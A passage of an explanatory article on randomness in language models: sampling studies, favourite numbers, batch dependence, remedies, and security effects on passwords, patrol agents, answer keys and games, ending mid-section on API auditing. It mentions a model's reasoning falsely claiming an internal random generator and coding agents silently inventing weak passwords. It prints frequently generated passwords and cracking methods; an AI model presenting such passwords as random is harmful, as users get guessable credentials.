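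In batches, the median model passed 7% of the tests, or one in 15. GPT-4o passed the most, with six, and three models passed none. With independent requests, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the coin test. Zhao and colleagues also found larger errors with independent requests, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the cumulative curves of the model's answers and the target. On the uniform target, GPT-4o's distance was 0.02 in a batch and 0.16 with independent requests. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25. On the coin, five models had a distance of 0.32 with independent requests, roughly what always answering heads would give.

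For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, they also varied the number of samples from 50 to 2,000. In batches, the distance from the target first fell, then rose beyond about 1,000 samples. They also report a slight rise for independent requests, which they interpret as a mismatch that larger samples expose. This interpretation is hard to accept because, if every call draws from the same distribution, the expected distance can only fall towards a fixed floor as the sample grows. A larger sample makes a test more likely to detect a mismatch but doesn't increase the mismatch itself, so the rise is more likely to be noise or a change in the service between calls.

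An early study, *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), found the opposite ranking, with single draws closer to the target than short batches. It tested LLaMA, an early family of open models, with up to ten example numbers in the prompt. Four of the five models were base models, trained only to predict text. The fifth had further training to follow instructions, and its errors were larger. Renda and colleagues suggested that batches might help a strong model whose single draws are badly off, which Zhao and colleagues later saw in models trained to follow instructions.

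### Favourite numbers

Single draws are biased because most of the probability falls on a few numbers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and compute these probabilities without taking any samples. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) did this for 18 families of open-weight models, using a prompt that asks for a random integer between 1 and N. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, times the probability that the model then stops. The stopping probability is needed because the answers 1 and 17 can begin with the same token.

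The calculation has no sampling error, so it needs no p-value. Ansari compared the result directly with the uniform target by the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|,

which is the share of probability that sits on the wrong integers. In 15 of the families, both the base model and the instruction-tuned model gave usable answers, and in all 15 the tuned model was less uniform. For integers from 1 to 30, the base version of OLMo-2-7B had a distance of only 0.063. Gemma-3-4b went from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after it, where the maximum is 0.967, because the tuned model answers 17 with probability 0.9996.

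Min-entropy measures how hard an answer is to guess. A fair draw from 30 integers has 4.9 bits. The OLMo base model, whose most likely answer has probability 0.045, has about 4.5 bits, and the tuned Qwen3-4B, which answers 17 with probability 0.98, has 0.03 bits.

Ansari tested the tuned models in 33 combinations of model and prompt format. When the range was 1 to 5, 3 was the most frequent answer in 30 combinations. When it was 1 to 10, 7 was the most frequent answer in 28. The favourites varied more between models over larger ranges. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, while Coronado-Blázquez (2025), who sampled six models in seven languages, found 37, 47 and 73. Tuned models also almost never returned 1 or the top number in the range, and they avoided multiples of 10.

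People have a similar bias. The psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka pooled surveys in which 1,770 people were asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and 28.4% chose 7. They conjectured that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and that 7 is what remains after ruling out the endpoints, the midpoint, the even digits and the multiples of 3. Ansari found that tuned models also avoided endpoints and, over the largest range, preferred odd numbers. However, the models hardly avoided the midpoint, and they avoided round numbers, which is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account.

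Larger models also return some values too often. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a study led by Google DeepMind, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) sent 1,024 separate requests for each target to two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The targets were the digits 0 to 9, a uniform number between 0 and 1, and a bell curve. All 12 goodness-of-fit tests rejected the intended distribution, and the largest p-value was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴². The order of the options in the prompt also affected the results. When asked to choose from "left, right, up, down, fire", a model returned "up" most often, but when the list began with "up" and "down", it returned "left" and "right" most often.

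Gu and colleagues also compared the probability of each digit before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. They turned off the written reasoning that normally precedes an answer and recorded each digit's probability of being the first token. The base version of OLMo3-7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. The post-trained version gave 69.4% to the digit 3, 15.5% to 7 and 0.02% to 1.

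Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, only partly corrects this. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so raising T from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root, rescaled so that the total is 1. For the post-trained OLMo3-7B, this lowers the share of the digit 3 from 69% to about 40% and raises the share of 1 to 0.7%, when both should be 10%. Higher temperatures would flatten the distribution over digits further, but they also raise the probability of every token that is not a digit.

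The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, along with two settings that exclude unlikely tokens, and their highest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸. At temperatures up to 10, the samples still failed and many answers became unreadable. Zhao and colleagues found no setting that fixed the problem in GPT-4o or Gemma 3. The settings that exclude unlikely tokens do not cause the problem. In Ansari's calculations, the most common one changed the distribution by a median total variation distance of only 0.035.

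Written reasoning doesn't help much either. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described running an internal random number generator, which the model doesn't have, and getting a 3. The model then answered 8. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

Models in use in September 2026 had the same problem. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six systems, including gpt-5.6-luna, claude-sonnet-5 and gemini-3.7-flash, for six different numbers from 1 to 49, with 200 separate calls to each. There are about 14 million possible tickets, so the chance of any repeat in 200 fair draws is about 1 in 700. gpt-5.6-luna returned only eight different tickets, one of them 101 times. Each system's most frequent ticket made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers, and the lowest number on each of these tickets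 was 7.

The same answers look almost normal in coarse summaries. Numbers from 1 to 31 made up 64% to 68% of each system's output, compared with 63% in a fair draw, and the average number was between 24.4 and 27.0, compared with 25. The wording of the request mattered more than these summaries suggest. The most frequent ticket from grok-4.5 made up 8% of its answers when Żatuchin asked for "six different random numbers" and 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery.

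### Patterns in the order of a batch

A model that writes a whole batch of numbers can avoid this collapse, because it predicts each number from text that includes the earlier ones. After several 7s in a row, another 7 becomes less likely. This brings the frequencies closer to the intended distribution, but it also makes the numbers depend on one another.

Gu and colleagues looked for this dependence by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for digits from 0 to 9 in four ways and plotting the autocorrelation of each sequence. Independent requests served as the baseline. When each request listed all the earlier answers, the digit frequencies came fairly close to uniform, but the autocorrelations at lags one to ten were slightly negative because the model tended to move away from its recent digits. When each request listed only the previous answer, the output jumped back and forth between low digits and 7,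 and the autocorrelation changed sign at every lag.

Batches could be even worse, and in the one Gu and colleagues plotted, the values repeated every ten places. If the repeating block contains every digit once, such a batch is the same kind of sequence as the digits 0 to 9 printed in order. They present this as a failure of some batches, not as typical.

They also repeated the batch request many times and looked at the first number in each batch. These numbers did not follow the target distribution, and for the bell curve they always fell within a very narrow range. Someone who takes only the first number from each batch will therefore get biased numbers, even if every batch looks right as a whole.

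Singh found the same split between frequencies and order in a small 2026 experiment with claude-opus-4-6 and gpt-5.4. The models produced numbers from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 255, either in batches or one at a time. Each of the eight combinations of model, range and method had eight runs of 125 numbers. The batches passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of uniformity but failed every test of independence. When asked for one number at a time, both models heavily favoured 7 in the smaller range and 173 in the larger, and claude-opus-4-6 returned 7 every time in the smaller range.

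The passes in Singh's experiment are weaker evidence than the failures. With 125 numbers, a sample can pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level with a gap of up to 0.12 between the observed and expected cumulative distributions, so a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. The batches from 0 to 255 passed no NIST tests, but 125 of these numbers make only 1,000 bits, too few for several tests in the suite. The autocorrelation result is stronger evidence, because autocorrelation was significant in all 32 batch runs. If Singh checked 20 lags in each run and counted a run as failed when any lag was significant at the 5% level, independent numbers would fail 64% of the time. Even then, all 32 runs would fail by chance less than once in a million experiments.

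Other text in the prompt can shift the numbers too. Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026), in *Prompting Luck*, replaced the random number generator of a simulated slot machine with gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each of the three reels showed a number from 1 to 10. When the prompt named 10 as a lucky number, the share of 10s in the output rose from an average of 1.7% to 15.9% in one game mode and from 8.8% to 15.3% in the other. Mentioning "10 o'clock" had no such effect. The results of a runs test also depended on whether the model had access to the earlier spins.

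### How the way of sampling decides the test

Separate calls that share no context give independent answers, so only the marginal distribution can be wrong. A chi-square or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect that error, and its p-value is valid. A runs test will pass about as often as it would for a perfect source, however strongly the model favours certain numbers, so a pass is not evidence of fidelity.

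Testing whether separate calls are independent can still expose a fault outside the model, because some services store answers and return them when the same prompt arrives again. Żatuchin did not check for this, so stored answers may account for some of the repeated tickets. Ansari's results do not have this weakness because they come directly from the probabilities.

In a batch, both the marginal distribution and independence can fail, so an auditor needs a test for each. Dependence also makes the standard p-value unreliable as a test of the marginal distribution alone. Repetition causes too many rejections, as when a tester records each coin toss ten times, while alternation causes too few. If a coin lands heads half of the time but switches sides on 60% of tosses, a chi-square test at the 1% level will reject a long sequence only about 0.16% of the time, because the switching keeps the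 counts more even than independent tosses would.

Zhao and colleagues describe batches as dependent on their own history, and even attribute the passes to self-correction within the response, but they apply the standard tests without adjusting for this dependence and include no test of independence. Their rejections are still sound, because the batch prompt asked for independent samples and that is the hypothesis the tests reject. The passes are weaker evidence. GPT-4o's passes on six of 15 tests showed that the frequencies looked right, but a sequence that repeated every ten values could also have passed a test against a uniform target. The results for independent requests do not have this problem.

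One result weakly suggests that the batches are too regular. The frequency in GPT-4o's batch of coin tosses was within 0.00004 of the reference frequency, while the typical error for 1,000 independent tosses is about 0.014. A match this close would happen by chance in up to 3% of batches, so one among the study's 11 models is not surprising.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that a model can get a marginal distribution right and the joint distribution wrong. They asked three models for pairs of numbers X and Y, each from a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. In batches, all three models passed the test on Y alone but failed when the test used only pairs with a positive X, where Y should tend to be positive too.

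To get a valid test of the marginal distribution in batches, an auditor can request many batches in separate calls and take one number from the same position in each, say the 50th. These numbers are independent, so the usual p-value holds. Repeating the test at other positions would catch the biased openings that Gu and colleagues found. This method requires 1,000 batches to get 1,000 usable numbers. Tests of order need fewer batches, as a single long one can be enough to reveal a repeating cycle.

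### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to put a random number in the prompt and ask the model only to convert it into the requested output. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639, drawn by a program, and asked it to pick one of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, which gives about 4.47, so it chose the fifth colour on the list. For a bell curve, the model applies the inverse of the curve's cumulative distribution function to the random number, which is the reverse of the probability integral transform.

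This works only if the model is good enough at arithmetic. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion parameters converted supplied numbers into digits whose frequencies passed a goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level, but models needed at least 8 billion to pass when the target was a bell curve. The four largest models all had a p-value of 0.23 on the digits, probably because they all converted the same inputs correctly. If so, the p-value reflects the supplied numbers rather than the models.

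A model can also work through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in writing if the prompt contains the code and a seed. Qwen3-8B reproduced the generator's uniform digits correctly 97.5% of the time. Drawing from a bell curve was harder because the generator's second step required multiplying very large numbers. The randomness still has to come from the seed. When Gu and colleagues let models choose their own seeds, the models favoured certain seeds and the output was biased again. Using a different seed for each call also doesn't keep the outputs secret if the seeds are easy to guess. In one of their examples, the seed is the request number plus a constant.

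Guo and colleagues tried to generate random outputs without an outside source of randomness. An earlier method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string and derive its answer from it. But these strings are also biased. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". Guo and colleagues' alternative, dual-seed comparison, has the model write two 16-character strings, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. The model records a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard computer ordering of characters, and a 0 otherwise. It then reads the 16 bits as a binary number, divides by 2¹⁶ to get a number between 0 and 1, and converts that to a sample from the target distribution.

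The comparison cancels a bias that both strings share. If the two characters are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to come later, however uneven the distribution may be. Only ties spoil the balance, because they count as 0:

P(bit = 1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 different characters in its random strings. Two characters from this set tie at least 3.4% of the time, so a 1 would come up at most 48.3% of the time. Skipping tied positions would remove this bias. A more serious weakness is that the model generates the second string with the first in its context, so the two may not be independent.

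In tests with five models and five continuous targets, dual-seed comparison had a smaller Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap than both direct requests and String Seed of Thought in 24 of 25 combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and the uniform target, the average gap fell from 0.332 with direct requests to 0.082. The samples were still not faithful in general, since the average gap was below the 5% threshold for 200 samples in only 12 of the 25 combinations, and never for Claude Opus 4.6. The error shrank further when a program, rather than the model, wrote the strings. Guo and colleagues also note that the method uses extra tokens and warn against using it for anything that must stay secret.

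Many current models can write and run code, which lets them draw numbers from a real pseudorandom generator, but a problem with the generator's seed can still make the numbers repeat. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a code tool, and the models wrote short programs that called Python's random number function without setting a seed. Separate calls still gave nearly deterministic results, probably because the environment that ran the code started each time from the same fixed seed. Such a cause cannot be found by inspecting the model.

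The samples improved when the prompt told the model to seed the generator from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro consistently did this and sampled correctly, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding line. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers too often. The current time is also a poor seed for generating secrets, because Python's standard clock reading can take only about four million values within a given second. An attacker who knows the second in which a program generated a key has at most that many seeds to try, even if the key is long.

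Gu and colleagues propose giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so each request continues the same random sequence instead of restarting it.

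## Passwords, answer keys and security patrols chosen by language models

A goodness-of-fit test can show conclusively that a model's choices depart from their target distribution, but not how much anyone could gain from the departure. When the choices have an opponent, such as a password thief or an intruder who watches a patrol, an auditor can measure how much better the opponent does by exploiting the pattern than they could do at best against the target distribution.

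### Fifty passwords from one model

*Vibe Password Generation*, published by the security company Irregular in February 2026, starts with 50 separate conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 received the prompt "Please generate a password." The model returned 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times, three others twice each, and the remaining 26 once each.

Password strength meters think highly of such strings. KeePass, a popular password manager, put one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits of entropy, and the estimator zxcvbn gave it "centuries" before anyone would crack it. A meter has only one string to work with. It looks for dictionary words and familiar formats, and if it finds none, it treats the characters as more or less random. With 70 possible characters, 16 random ones carry

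16 × log₂ 70 = 98 bits.

A password's entropy depends on the process that produced it. The same 16 characters that would be a strong password from a uniform generator are a very weak one from Claude Opus 4.6. No strength meter can distinguish the two cases unless its dictionary includes the passwords the model often generates.

Some obvious patterns in the list are nearly useless to a thief and do far less damage than the repetition of whole passwords. For example, no password contains the same character twice. A random 16-character password has this property about 16% of the time, so the chance of 50 in a row is less than 1 in 10³⁰. A thief who knows the rule can skip every candidate with a repeated character, but this only makes the search about six times shorter, which saves 2.7 bits out of 98.

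### Two estimates of entropy

Irregular estimated the passwords' entropy in two ways, the first of which uses character statistics. Of the 50 passwords, 26 start with G, nine with k and seven with g. The Shannon entropy of the first character is therefore 2.08 bits, compared with 6.13 for a uniform draw. Irregular repeated the calculation for every position and added up the results, which gave about 27 bits for the whole password.

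This sum ignores the dependence between characters. For any joint distribution,

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ),

and the two sides are equal only if the positions are independent. In Irregular's list they are far from independent. The second character is `$` after T, 9 after K and 7 after everything else, so anyone who knows the first character knows the second. Taken alone, the second character has 0.48 bits of entropy, and after the first it has none. The third has 1.10 bits alone and 0.08 bits after the first two. Adding up positions therefore gives 3.66 bits for the first three characters, while counting the three-character openings directly gives 2.16. The 26 passwords that start with G even share their first eight characters.

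So 27 bits is a rough upper limit on the entropy. The true value could be higher, because a sample of 50 misses rare characters and makes each position look slightly more predictable than it is.

For the second estimate, Irregular used the probabilities that OpenAI's interface returns for GPT-5.2, which cover the five most likely tokens at each step. In this model's passwords, the tokens are basically single characters. The first character was v with probability 46%, and its entropy was about 2.19 bits. Most later characters had less than 1 bit, and the 15th was a 2 with probability 99.7%. The 20-character password had about 20 bits in total, compared with more than 120 for 20 random characters.

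This method handles the dependence between characters better than the first one does, although Irregular warns that this dependence makes the result only an estimate. The model computes each set of probabilities with the earlier characters already in place, and the average of such totals over many runs is exactly the Shannon entropy of the whole password. However, Irregular followed only one run, which was untypical because it began with a capital V. It also treated all characters outside the top five as a single character. For the first position, those characters have a combined probability of 18.7%, and spreading that evenly over 65 characters would add 1.1 bits.

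### What the first guess is worth

Irregular reads 20 bits as roughly a million guesses. That conversion is right if about a million passwords are equally likely. But a thief starts with the most likely password, so min-entropy is the better measure here. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is

−log₂ (18/50) = 1.47 bits,

and a thief who tries `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` first is right 36% of the time.

This figure is uncertain because it comes from only 50 passwords. The 95% confidence interval for the password's true share runs from about 23% to 51%, which puts min-entropy between 1 and 2.1 bits. NIST's most common value formula gives 0.9 bits. The password is too predictable to use at any of these values.

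Further guesses add less. A thief who tries all 30 passwords on the list should open about 48% of new accounts. This estimate comes from removing one password at a time from the sample of 50 and checking whether the other 49 include a copy, which they do in 24 cases. The list matches all 50 passwords in the sample, but that overstates its success on new accounts because the list was made from that sample. The method is due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

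Irregular's own data allow a small check on it. The 50 passwords came from a temperature of 0.7, and Irregular also generated ten at 1.0, the highest setting that Claude accepts. Two of the ten were again `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, and two more were on the list of 30, so the list would have opened four out of ten. (At temperature 0, all ten were the favourite.)

| Source of the password | Success on first guess | Success within 30 guesses |
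|---|---|---|
| 16 random characters, 98 bits | 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| Equally likely passwords, 27 bits | 1 in 134 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | About 48% |

The difference between the second and third rows determines which defences work. Suppose a login page locks an account after five wrong attempts. If each password is chosen evenly from about a million possibilities (20 bits), five guesses succeed on about one account in 200,000, so the lock makes even a short password fairly safe, but it does very little for a password that a thief can guess on the first attempt.

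The thief needs to know or suspect where the password came from, and to have a list of guesses that fits the conditions under which the model wrote it. Irregular accessed Claude through a cloud service that omits the standing instructions in Anthropic's own apps, and notes that those apps may behave differently.

### Distinct passwords can still be predictable

Counting repeats works for Claude Opus 4.6 because its passwords repeat so often. The 50 GPT-5.2 passwords in Irregular's study, counting only the first from each response, include just one repeat, `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$`. If GPT-5.2 chose evenly among a million passwords, a sample of 50 would contain a repeat only about once in 800 samples, so some of its passwords are probably much more likely than one in a million. One repeat is too little evidence to say how much more likely.

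GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords and keys, extended the study to 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each model. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but they reused fragments. The string `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GPT-5.2's passwords, about 41 billion times as often as it would in random passwords, and `Gx#8dL` appeared in 96% of Llama-3.3-70b's. The GPT-5 models would pass a test that counts only complete repeats. They would also pass most chi-square tests on whole passwords, because nearly every count is 0 or 1.

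To capture these fragments, GitGuardian trained *Markov chains*, simple models that predict each character from the one before it. Given a new password from a language model, the chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. The chains can also generate password guesses. GitGuardian used an existing mode of John the Ripper, a standard cracking program, to produce strings in the style of Claude Opus 4.6. GitGuardian didn't report how many real passwords such guesses would match.

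Both studies found the models predictable, but they disagree about the details. In Irregular's sample, 21 of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords begin with `vQ7!mZ`, while GitGuardian found that string in only 6%. GitGuardian also reports that Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter, whereas 30 of Irregular's 50 began with a capital. Differences in prompts or settings probably explain this. An attacker's list of guesses based on one set-up may therefore do much worse in another.

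### Kaspersky's test with a cracking algorithm

In an earlier study, Alexey Antonov of the security company Kaspersky (2025) generated 1,000 passwords each with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, and tested them with a machine-learning algorithm. Antonov had built the algorithm the year before to test password strength, not specifically for passwords from language models. It classified 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's as too weak.

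DeepSeek and Llama sometimes took ordinary words and replaced letters with digits or symbols, as in `P@ssw0rd1` or `S1mP1eL1on`, and cracking programs try such substitutions early. By comparison, Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026) found that a single graphics card could crack 60% of 231 million leaked passwords within an hour. Llama and DeepSeek may do worse than people, but the percentages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 study doesn't state how quickly a password had to be cracked to count as too weak.

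ChatGPT's better score shows only that its passwords resist an attack aimed at familiar password habits. Kaspersky printed five of them as examples, and three, `qLUx@^9Wp#YZ`, `LU#@^9WpYqxZ` and `YLU@x#Wp9q^Z`, are rearrangements of the same 12 characters. There are about 479 million ways to arrange 12 characters, which is 28.8 bits, while 12 random characters from a set of 70 have 73.5 bits. Websites normally store a *hash*, a scrambled version of the password. A thief who steals the hash can test guesses against it. If the site used MD5, an old and fast hashing method, the graphics card in Kaspersky's 2026 tests could make 220 billion guesses per second and try every arrangement in about two milliseconds. A slower hashing method would make this take longer, and the thief would first have to notice the pattern.

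Kaspersky found that between 26% and 32% of each model's passwords lacked a digit or a special character. This is not evidence of non-randomness, because a uniform generator leaves them out about as often, though Kaspersky treated it as a human-like lapse. If a generator draws 12 characters uniformly from 26 capitals, 26 small letters, ten digits and eight symbols, 36% of its passwords will lack at least one of the two. Requiring both narrows the uniform distribution slightly, and many websites do so to stop people from choosing plain words.

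### Coding agents and what has changed

A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's behalf, may make up a password while setting up a database and not mention it. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a password, the user may then not know that a language model chose it. The agent can instead run `openssl rand`, a standard command that draws on the operating system's secure randomness. This also avoids the fixed seeds that made code-based sampling repeat outputs in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

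Newer agents more often generate passwords with a command such as `openssl rand`. Irregular found that Claude Code usually wrote the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5 and usually called such a command when it ran on Opus 4.6. Changing "generate" to "suggest" in the prompt was enough to bring back passwords written by the model, and the same change had the same effect on Google's Gemini-CLI. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, sometimes used secure randomness and sometimes wrote the password directly, reasoning that it was a "strong random password".

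All of these versions predate the study, so the shift towards `openssl rand` was not a response to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not replied to Gizmodo's request for comment when it reported on Irregular's findings. Irregular advises developers to use technical controls to block passwords written by the model, and to treat written instructions to the agent as secondary. It believes that changing the prompt or temperature cannot fix the weakness of passwords the model generates directly.

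The number of such passwords in use is much less clear. GitGuardian applied its Markov chains to 34 million passwords that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified 28,000 of them, or one in about 1,200, as generated by language models. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread. Even that count may be too high, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,200 human or random passwords would produce the same total, and GitGuardian gives no false-alarm rate for this search. But there is some direct evidence, since 41 of the 8,700 code changes containing a suspected Anthropic password listed Claude as a co-author.

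### A patrol that an attacker can watch

A password is a single choice that must stay secret, but in other settings an opponent can watch many choices before acting. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models, in 1,024 separate requests each, to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D. They instructed the models to give every server the same probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit the agent.

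The attacker knows the agent's habits and attacks one server. The attack fails if the agent is inspecting that server and succeeds otherwise. If the agent inspects server i with probability pᵢ, the attacker does best by choosing the server with the smallest pᵢ, and succeeds with probability

1 − min pᵢ.

If four probabilities add up to 1, at least one of them is 1/4 or less, so this attacker can always succeed at least 75% of the time. An agent that picks each option with equal probability limits the attacker to exactly 75%, and any other set of probabilities lets the attacker succeed more often.

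The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70.0% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%. A rise in the attacker's success rate from 75% to 99.9% reduces the defender's chance of stopping the attack from one in four to one in 1,000.

The formula slightly overstates the attacker's success rate because it uses the smallest of four observed shares, selected after the fact. If an agent chose each option with equal probability, its smallest share in 1,024 calls would still be about 23.4%, and the formula would give a success rate of 76.6%. The rates for the models are far higher.

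An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time against any agent, however unevenly it inspects, because the four inspection probabilities average 1/4. An attacker can do better against Gemini 3.1 Pro after watching only ten inspections, which will most likely all be of B and C, and can then attack A or D with almost no risk.

Since the calls shared no context, the four probabilities are all that an attacker could exploit. An agent with a memory, or one that writes the whole schedule in a single response, needs a stricter test. Suppose it inspects A, B, C and D in strict rotation, like the repeated digits 0 to 9. Each server gets exactly a quarter of the inspections, so the formula still gives 75%, but an attacker who has seen the last inspection can attack elsewhere and succeed every time. To cover such cases, the probabilities in the formula have to be conditional on what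 the attacker has seen:

average over histories of (1 − min P(i | history)).

A weaker pattern can be just as harmful. Suppose the agent chooses among the four servers at random but never inspects the same one twice in a row. Each server again gets 25% of the inspections in the long run, and nobody can tell which of the other three comes next. But the attacker only needs to know that the server just inspected will be unguarded in the next round. If the agent repeats itself too rarely, say 15% of the time instead of 25%, attacking the last inspected server succeeds 85% of the time.

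This habit is realistic for a language model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to move away from its recent digits when it could see them. Gu and colleagues did not test the patrol agent with a history of its earlier choices. If the same tendency appeared there, providing that history would improve the agent's score on a chi-square test but still leave the attacker a good target. In the passwords, avoiding repeated characters gave a thief less than three bits of information.

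### Answer keys

Students who guess on a multiple-choice test can benefit if the correct answers favor certain positions. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical questions each in separate calls, with a prompt that asked for the correct answers to be uniformly distributed over A, B, C and D. All six models failed the chi-square test for uniformity. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. Gu and colleagues also found a strong bias toward C in Gemini models.

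A student who knows nothing about medicine and answers C to every question would score 54.6% on average on a test written by GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 25% on a fair test. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 50, the student would pass GPT-OSS-120B's test about 85% of the time and a fair test less than once in a million attempts.

Students with some knowledge gain too. One who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would get 62.5% on a fair test and 77% on this one. The bias also helps with elimination. If the student has narrowed a question down to A and C, and the position has nothing to do with the content, C is right with probability

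54.6 / (54.6 + 4.5) = 0.92,

where a fair test would leave an even chance. A question that should separate good students from weak ones then mostly rewards knowledge of the answer key's habits.

The student has to know which letter to favour, and that letter differs between models. They would soon learn it from old tests from the same source or from feedback on the first 20 questions. As with the patrol, a strict rotation would be even worse, because a student who noticed it could score 100%.

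The fix takes almost no effort. The model can write the question with the correct answer in any position, and a program can then shuffle the options. Only options that refer to others by position, such as "both A and B", need care. For the patrol, a program can pick the server at random, and the model can then inspect it.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Repeated games let an opponent use everything considered so far, both the overall frequencies and the dependence of each move on earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, let a player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and let a win count +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and so gains r − s per round on average. Going through the other two moves in the same way, the best the opponent can do is

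max (r − s, p − r, s − p).

These three numbers add up to zero, so the largest is positive unless all three are zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. Playing each move with probability 1/3 is therefore the only strategy the opponent can't exploit.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Randomness* that language models can state the correct probabilities for such games but systematically fail to play by them. They call this a gap between cognition and behaviour. Gu and colleagues saw the same gap in the patrol, where strong models recognised that uniform inspection was best but still favoured one or two servers.

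The payoff formula gives the expected loss from a given deviation. Against a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper gains 0.1 per round on average. After 100 rounds the opponent leads by ten on average, with a standard deviation of about eight, so many matches of that length would still end nearly level or with the opponent behind.

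Dependence between moves can lead to much larger losses. A player who never repeats a move but otherwise picks evenly still plays each move a third of the time. After rock, this player's next move must be paper or scissors, so an opponent who answers with scissors wins half the time and draws the other half, for an average gain of 0.5 per round. An audit that only compared frequencies with one third would rank this player above the one with 40% rock, although this player loses five times as much per round to an opponent who remembers the last move.

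To measure such losses, an auditor needs an opponent that tries to exploit the model. Human play is a convenient comparison, but a program tuned to human habits may miss those of a model. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans* describes a study by Caroline Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Google that found clear differences between the strategies of people and models in this game. Matches between two language models are even less informative. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, used GPT-4o mini for games of this kind. When two copies of a model play each other under the same conditions, the average payoff is zero by symmetry, even if both copies are completely predictable. Their moves can reveal a bias, but the score does not measure how much either copy would lose to an opponent that learns from earlier rounds.

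## Checking whether an API serves the model it advertises

Companies sell access to language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and get text back. The customer pays for a named model but can't see which model wrote the answer. An auditor checks whether the API's outputs follow the named model's output distribution, however predictable those outputs are. If the named model nearly always answers 7 when asked for a random digit, a faithful provider's answers must also nearly always be 7, and a provider that returned perfectly random digits would fail the audit.

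If the advertised model is open-weight, an auditor can run a copy, collect a reference sample and compare it with the API's outputs using a two-sample test. A table of expected counts for every possible answer would be too large to write down, because Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ answers of 50 tokens.

### Why a provider's outputs drift

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider may cut costs through *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every possible next token. A provider may also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), put a hidden system prompt before the customer's request, or send some requests to a cheaper model.

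Other changes happen without the provider intending them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes several from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Rogue employees or bad updates altered the chatbot Grok's system prompts on three occasions. An audit can therefore be useful even to a customer who trusts the provider's intentions.

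### Model Equality Testing

The standard method comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). In the paper's main experiment, the auditor takes 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages and asks both the API and a reference copy of the model to continue each one, with the same settings. Each returns an average of ten continuations per excerpt, up to 50 tokens long.

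The auditor then needs a *kernel*, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Let x and x′ be reference answers to a prompt, and y and y′ the API's answers to it. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

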